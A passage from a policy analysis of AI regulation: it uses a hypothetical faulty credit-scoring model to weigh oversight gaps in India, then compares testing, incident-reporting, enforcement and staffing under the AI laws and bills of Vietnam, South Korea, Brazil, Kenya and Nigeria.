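| Refused applicants complain | The bank, then the RBI's ombudsman | Power: the ombudsman's 2021 scheme excludes banks' commercial decisions |
| Somebody has to find the cause | The safety institute could send testers | Staff of any known number, and a duty to help |
| The same update affects insurers and recruiters | The governance group could compare cases | Staff, a working incident database and seats for the regulators |
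| The model needs repair | The RBI can order the bank to stop using it | Power over the foreign developer |

Draft rules that the RBI published in August 2024 would require lenders to validate their credit models before use and review them at least once a year. This would be an improvement, but the bank would do the validation itself or pay someone else to do it. With yearly reviews, the update could also go unnoticed for up to a year, which would mean up to 14,400 extra refusals.

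Complaints may not fill the gap. The guidelines recommend complaint channels in several languages, but an applicant who sees only her own refusal cannot tell that Hindi speakers with the same income got loans. If she goes to the ombudsman, the bank can reply that lending decisions are its own to make.

It is also unclear whether the bank has broken a rule. The RBI's long-standing fair-practice code for lenders forbids discrimination by sex, caste or religion but doesn't mention language. An examiner could prove that the program treats Odia speakers worse and still have trouble identifying a violation. The RBI could settle this by adding "language" to the code.

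An expert committee set up by the Reserve Bank of India (RBI) has recommended a "tolerant" attitude to first-time or one-off errors by AI in finance. Ravindran and colleagues note the recommendation but leave enforcement to each regulator. The aim is sensible, because a bank that expects a severe penalty for every mistake will hide its mistakes. But a bank could describe a faulty update as a single error even though it affected thousands of people. The RBI could reserve its tolerance for banks that find the fault themselves and report it within, say, a month.

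Even without tolerance, the fine might be trivial. After six months the program has wrongly refused 7,200 people. An average RBI penalty of 1.55 million rupees would come to about 215 rupees, or $2.40, for each of them. An order to stop using the program for new applications would hurt the bank far more, and the RBI wouldn't need to understand the foreign model to issue it.

The RBI could close several of these gaps without waiting for the AI law, because it can already give banks binding directions. It could require banks to report monthly approval rates by language, report any sudden drop, and use contracts that oblige suppliers to announce model updates. IIT Madras or another university could write the test applications in Odia. None of this would help someone whose job application goes through screening software built on the same model, because India has no regulator for recruiters equivalent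 to the RBI.

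## Assessment designs in Brazil, South Korea, Vietnam, Kenya and Nigeria

South Korea and Vietnam have AI laws in force, while Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria have bills. India is still preparing to consult the public on a law. The five laws and bills all leave most testing before release to companies, and the table shows what remains for the state. "Unknown" means there is no confirmed rule or figure.

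| Country and status | Body | Test before release | Monitoring | Power to stop a system | Known resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil: bill, approved by the Senate only | Data protection authority, coordinating sector regulators | Company's own impact assessment for high-risk systems | Reports of serious incidents | Yes, in the Senate's text | Unknown for AI work |
| South Korea: law in force since January 2026 | Science ministry | Company's own risk management | Investigations of suspected violations | Yes, by order | A safety institute without enforcement powers; enforcement staff and budget unknown |
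| Vietnam: law in force since March 2026 | Science ministry | Self-classification; a further check for high-risk systems, sometimes by an outside body | Periodic inspections, samples and incident reports | Yes | Inspection staff and budget unknown |
| Kenya: bill | New AI Commissioner | Company's own assessment of risks and human rights | Audits, complaints and a public register | Enforcement notices; no suspension power in the official summary | Sources of money named, but no amounts or staff numbers |
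| Nigeria: bill | A regulator and a minister | Provider's own risk assessment | Minister's yearly report; no duty to report serious incidents | Unknown | Unknown |

### Vietnam: risk classes and checks before use

Vietnam's AI law has three risk classes, according to the translation in *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) from VGP, the government's news portal. High-risk systems could significantly harm people's lives, health or rights, or the public interest. Medium-risk systems could mislead people who don't realise they are dealing with AI. Everything else is low-risk.

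In Vietnam, the provider chooses the system's risk class. If the class is medium or high, the provider prepares a dossier and notifies the Ministry of Science and Technology through a national website before anyone uses the system. The website is meant to return an identification code automatically, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026), so no official has to read the dossier first. In China, by contrast, officials can delay a launch until they are satisfied with the model's answers. But Vietnam's website had not opened by 5 June 2026, five weeks after the decree on filing took effect, and the government had announced no formal alternative.

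High-risk systems also need a conformity assessment, which checks that they meet the law's requirements, such as those on data quality and human oversight. An approved outside organisation must carry out the assessment for some uses, while the provider may do it for others. A decision that took effect in August assigns one of these routes to each of 46 kinds of high-risk system, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Vietnam identifies high-risk AI systems across six sectors* (2026). Transport accounts for 31 of the 46 and banking for two.

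The loan program is on the list only if it decides without a credit officer's independent approval. The ministry would therefore need to check how often officers overrule it.

After release, the authorities inspect high-risk systems periodically and a sample of medium-risk ones. They check low-risk systems mainly after an incident or complaint. They can order a company to suspend, recall or reassess a system. Companies have 72 hours to report an urgent serious incident and five working days to report other serious incidents. The law's definition of a serious incident includes events that only risk causing significant harm, so it could cover the near misses that the EU and California mostly leave out.

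The rules address the loan program's main problem less well. Companies have to classify AI systems but not models on their own (index.vn), so the foreign developer would not have to file anything when it updated its model. The program's maker would have to reassess the program after a significant change, but could do so only if it noticed the change. Foreign providers of high-risk systems need a contact point in Vietnam, and those whose systems require outside certification need a commercial presence or an authorised representative. Tilleke & Gibbins say it remains unclear how this last rule applies to services sold from abroad.

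Vietnam has a useful liability rule that doesn't depend on inspectors. If a high-risk AI system causes damage even though everyone followed the rules, the company using it has to compensate the victim and can then try to recover the money from the provider or developer. Someone wrongly refused a loan could therefore claim from the local lender instead of pursuing a foreign company, though she would still have to show that the system caused her loss.

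The law leaves the size of fines to a government decree. Existing systems in finance, health and education have until 1 September 2027 to comply, and most others have until 1 March 2027. But the authorities can suspend a dangerous system in the meantime. Systems launched within six months of the August decision also have to comply by 1 March. A new loan program could therefore have to comply six months before an older competitor.

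The ministry is setting up an AI development fund, according to VOV's *Vietnam to establish national AI development fund*. The law's priorities for the fund are infrastructure, research, companies and training, so little of the money may go to inspectors.

### South Korea: two tests and a year without fines

South Korea's Framework Act on AI took effect on 22 January 2026. It covers some systems because of their use and some because of their size. "High-impact" systems are those used in areas such as healthcare, energy, hiring and loan screening. The companies behind them must manage risks, keep a human in control and be able to explain results. A company that is unsure whether its system is high-impact can ask the science ministry.

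The second group is very large models, for which the enforcement decree sets a threshold of 10^26 computing operations. Their developers have to identify and reduce risks throughout the model's life and report the results to the ministry. Schwab and colleagues found that, of the twenty jurisdictions they studied, only the EU and South Korea define general-purpose models partly by capability and can designate a model for regulation. However, the Korean Act doesn't name the catastrophic risks that people worry about most with such models, including loss of human control and help with making biological weapons.

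Schwab and colleagues relied on published outside estimates, which indicate that no Korean company had trained a model above the threshold by the end of July 2026. For now, the duty on large models therefore concerns foreign developers. The Act requires the biggest foreign companies to appoint a representative in South Korea.

The ministry can investigate a suspected violation and order the company to stop or correct it. The maximum fine for ignoring the order is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The grace period gives small firms time to learn the rules before a mistake costs them money. It makes almost no difference to a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model, since a $20,000 fine wouldn't deter it anyway. The ministry's orders and the publicity around them matter more to such a company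 than the fine.

South Korea has the most resources of the five countries, and its safety institute can test models. But the institute has no enforcement powers, so its findings have no effect until the ministry acts on them.

### Brazil: one coordinator for many regulators

Brazil's Senate approved its AI bill on 10 December 2024, after nearly 200 amendments (Brasil de Fato, 2024). The bill reached the lower house, the Chamber of Deputies, in March 2025. In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, delayed the vote because deputies were still writing their own version and he wanted an agreement with the Senate first (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). In July Congress put the vote off until after the October elections (Startupi, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*, 2026). On 1 October the bill was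 still under discussion in the Chamber, with 37 related proposals attached (Senado Notícias, *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada*, 2026).

The Senate's text would make the data protection authority the coordinator of a national system of regulators. The central bank would continue to supervise lenders, and the health regulator would continue to supervise medical devices. In fields with no regulator, the data protection authority would itself supervise AI, so someone rejected by a recruiter's software could complain to it. But in those fields it would have no existing inspectors or company records to draw on.

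Companies would have to assess the impact of a high-risk system before releasing it and report serious incidents afterwards. The authorities could suspend a system or fine a company up to 2% of its Brazilian turnover, capped at 50 million reais per violation (about $9 million, assuming 5.5 reais to the dollar). This cap is more than 400 times South Korea's maximum fine.

The coordinating system also depends on a second bill. Under Brazil's constitution, only the president can propose laws that create executive bodies or give them new tasks, and the government has sent Congress a companion bill to set up the system. An opinion article in Jornal Empresas e Negócios (2026) warns that the main bill promises predictability but could produce the opposite unless Congress changes it. If Congress passed only the main bill, companies would have duties but might not know who could enforce them.

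Some existing bodies in Brazil have already made rules on AI. Schwab and colleagues describe a 2025 resolution by the council that oversees Brazil's courts, which requires courts to assess the AI they use and have those assessments audited. A 2026 resolution by the electoral court covers synthetic campaign material. These bodies could act quickly because they already had authority over courts and campaigns, but their resolutions don't cover other areas, such as lending.

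### Kenya and Nigeria: heavy duties on providers

Kenya's bill had its first reading in the Senate on 2 April 2026, and parliament had not passed it by the end of July. It would create an Artificial Intelligence Commissioner, whose duties appear in Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026). Providers and users of high-risk systems would have to assess the risks and the effects on human rights before deployment. The Commissioner would have to review these assessments only for systems used in the public sector. This limit is sensible for a small office, because people can rarely switch to another provider when a government system serves them badly.

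The Commissioner would also audit systems, monitor the market, investigate complaints, keep a public register, write standards, run sandboxes and educate the public about AI. The bill would let the Commissioner delegate powers to other statutory regulators, which looks like the only realistic way to do this much work. For example, the central bank could handle the loan program.

Kenya's high-risk class is also very broad, covering systems used in "critical sectors", including healthcare, education, agriculture, finance and employment. It could therefore include a spelling checker used by a bank. Vietnam's list is narrower because it describes particular tasks. A definition in the Kenyan bill, quoted by the law firm Oraro & Company, leaves the details to regulations, so the government could still narrow the class.

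A person who deploys a high-risk system without the required assessment could face a fine of up to 5 million shillings (about $38,000 at an assumed 130 shillings to the dollar), two years in prison, or both. If compliance costs the maker of the loan program $50,000, as in the earlier example, the fine wouldn't deter it even if conviction were certain. Prison might deter its directors, who would also be guilty if they knew of the offence and failed to exercise due diligence, but the threat is weak for a director who never visits Kenya.

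The Commissioner could inspect systems, summon witnesses, issue enforcement notices and impose fines. TechCabal's *Kenya’s AI bill creates a new digital sheriff with sweeping powers* (2026) also lists access to training data. The digest does not mention an express power to suspend a system or a duty on foreign providers to appoint a local representative. Since the duties also apply to companies that use AI, the Commissioner could act against a Kenyan lender when it cannot act against the developer.

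The Commissioner would serve a five-year term, which would give some protection from political pressure. But the president could dismiss the Commissioner for "incompetence" on a minister's recommendation, and the office's budget would depend on parliament each year.

Nigeria's draft, a 2025 bill on the digital economy, had also not become law by the end of July 2026. Schwab and colleagues place the Kenyan and Nigerian drafts among the most demanding for providers in their sample. Nigeria's would require providers to assess risks, and a regulator would accredit AI auditors. The pollution audits in Gujarat show that accreditation isn't enough if companies choose and pay their own auditors.

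The minister would publish a yearly report on compliance and on AI's effects in each sector. But Schwab and colleagues found no requirement in Nigeria to report serious incidents. If the loan program developed its fault at a random point in the year, the next annual report would come an average of about six months later. By then, the program would have wrongly refused about 7,200 people, and the report might not mention them. Nigeria could fix this cheaply by adding the one-page incident notice described earlier.

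### How many decisions Vietnam's law requires

A design is too ambitious for a weak regulator if it requires more expert decisions a year than the staff can make. Vietnam's design is the easiest of the five to check because its list specifies 46 kinds of system. If ten systems of each kind were in use and the authorities spent 15 days inspecting each one every three years, the 460 systems would require 2,300 days of inspection a year.

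Suppose they also check 50 medium-risk systems for two days each, answer 200 classification questions at half a day each, and spend 60 days on serious incidents. This brings the total to 2,560 days. If a tester has 120 days a year for this work, as in the earlier staffing examples, Vietnam needs about 21 testers. Apart from the 46, these figures are guesses, and the number of systems of each kind affects the result most.

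| Systems of each kind | High-risk systems | Testers needed to inspect each every three years | Testers needed in the first year to examine each before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 138 | 8 | 19 |
| 10 | 460 | 21 | 60 |
| 30 | 1,380 | 60 | 175 |

The last column shows how much work Vietnam avoids by letting providers and outside organisations do the assessments before release. Even so, four testers could not keep up. Their other duties would leave them 220 days a year, enough for 14 or 15 inspections, so inspecting all 460 systems would take more than 30 years. If they instead spent half a day on each high-risk dossier, they could read nearly all of them once a year, but they would have no time for inspections.

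Dividing the work between ministries would greatly reduce the number of testers the science ministry needs. If each kind of system were equally common, 310 of the 460 would be in transport. If transport officials inspected those, the science ministry would need only eight or nine testers. The law already requires other ministries to share the supervision, though a railway inspector may need training before testing train-traffic software.

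South Korea has more testers to draw on but gives its ministry less routine work. The ministry investigates when it suspects a violation or receives a complaint, but doesn't have to inspect every high-impact system on a schedule. If 1,000 companies a year asked whether their systems were high-impact, and each answer took half a day, four or five experts could handle the requests. But without required inspections, the ministry may never look at a faulty system that nobody complains about.

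Kenya's compulsory reviews are also manageable. Reading 500 public-sector assessments at half a day each would take 250 days of work, which about two experts could do. The audits, complaints and education programmes would take up far more of the Commissioner's time.

Vietnam could make its workload realistic by requiring a first inspection only for systems that affect many people, and a later one only after a complaint, an incident or a major update. Otherwise, inspectors will probably visit the companies that are easiest to reach and postpone the rest.

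### Are these laws copies of the EU's?

Critics object that countries are copying the EU's AI Act without the EU's resources. Many of the concepts in Vietnam's law come from the Act, according to the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia (*New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026*). TechCabal describes the Kenyan bill as "borrowing heavily" from it. Vellum's *Examining Kenya’s Artificial Intelligence Bill Amid Geopolitical Pressure and Regulatory Challenges* reports that some people in Kenyan technology policy considered the bill premature and influenced from abroad. Ngugi (2026) says the big question was whether the bill's ambition matched Kenya's reality (*AI Bill Moves to Senate Committee as Public Input Window Opens*).

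They have good reason to worry. The EU had to postpone its rules for high-risk systems even though it has more than 140 people in its AI Office and authorities in 27 member states. Schwab and colleagues checked their sample with a rough score that combined economic weight, computing resources, AI institutions and other measures, and Kenya came last among the twenty jurisdictions.

Countries have also copied the part of the Act that takes the most staff to supervise. Schwab and colleagues found that the EU's category of high-risk systems has spread, while no other jurisdiction in their sample has adopted its category of general-purpose models by name. A country may have thousands of high-risk systems but use only a few dozen underlying models. But the companies using the systems are local, so a weak regulator has a better chance of making them comply.

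Supporters can reply that the laws respond to local problems. A University of Nairobi (2026) briefing calls the Kenyan bill necessary because digital lenders already score borrowers from data about their phones, transactions and social networks. The central bank's 2022 rules recognise this kind of lending but don't regulate how the algorithms decide. Kenya's high-risk sectors include agriculture, and Vietnam's list has seven kinds of system in ethnic and religious affairs, more than it has in banking and healthcare combined.

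Vietnam's AI law closely mirrors the EU's but puts more weight on digital sovereignty and domestic AI, according to Digital Watch's *Vietnam AI Law establishes comprehensive risk based governance framework*. For example, important applications in essential sectors must run on national AI infrastructure once the prime minister has listed them.

The reply is convincing about the choice of risks, but less so about institutions. Kenya's credit-scoring problem is real, but the central bank could probably address it sooner by amending its 2022 rules than parliament could by creating a Commissioner. Brazil's plan to coordinate existing regulators fits its institutions better, although it has been in the Chamber of Deputies for more than 18 months.

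Copying can also save work, as in Vietnam, where the decree accepts equivalent international technical documents and a foreign company can reuse what it prepared for another country. Schwab and colleagues review an argument that developers can sell the same model everywhere but supply full documentation only where the law requires it. On this view, a country without such a law gets less information, even though the developer could share it with little extra work. Others argue that developers who follow the EU's code of practice change the model itself, which would benefit users everywhere.

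Vietnam can't count on borrowing everything it needs from the EU in time. Its deadline for existing credit-scoring systems is 1 September 2027, three months before the EU's rules for such systems begin. If the EU's technical standards are late again, Vietnamese inspectors will have to decide for themselves what makes a credit-scoring system sound.
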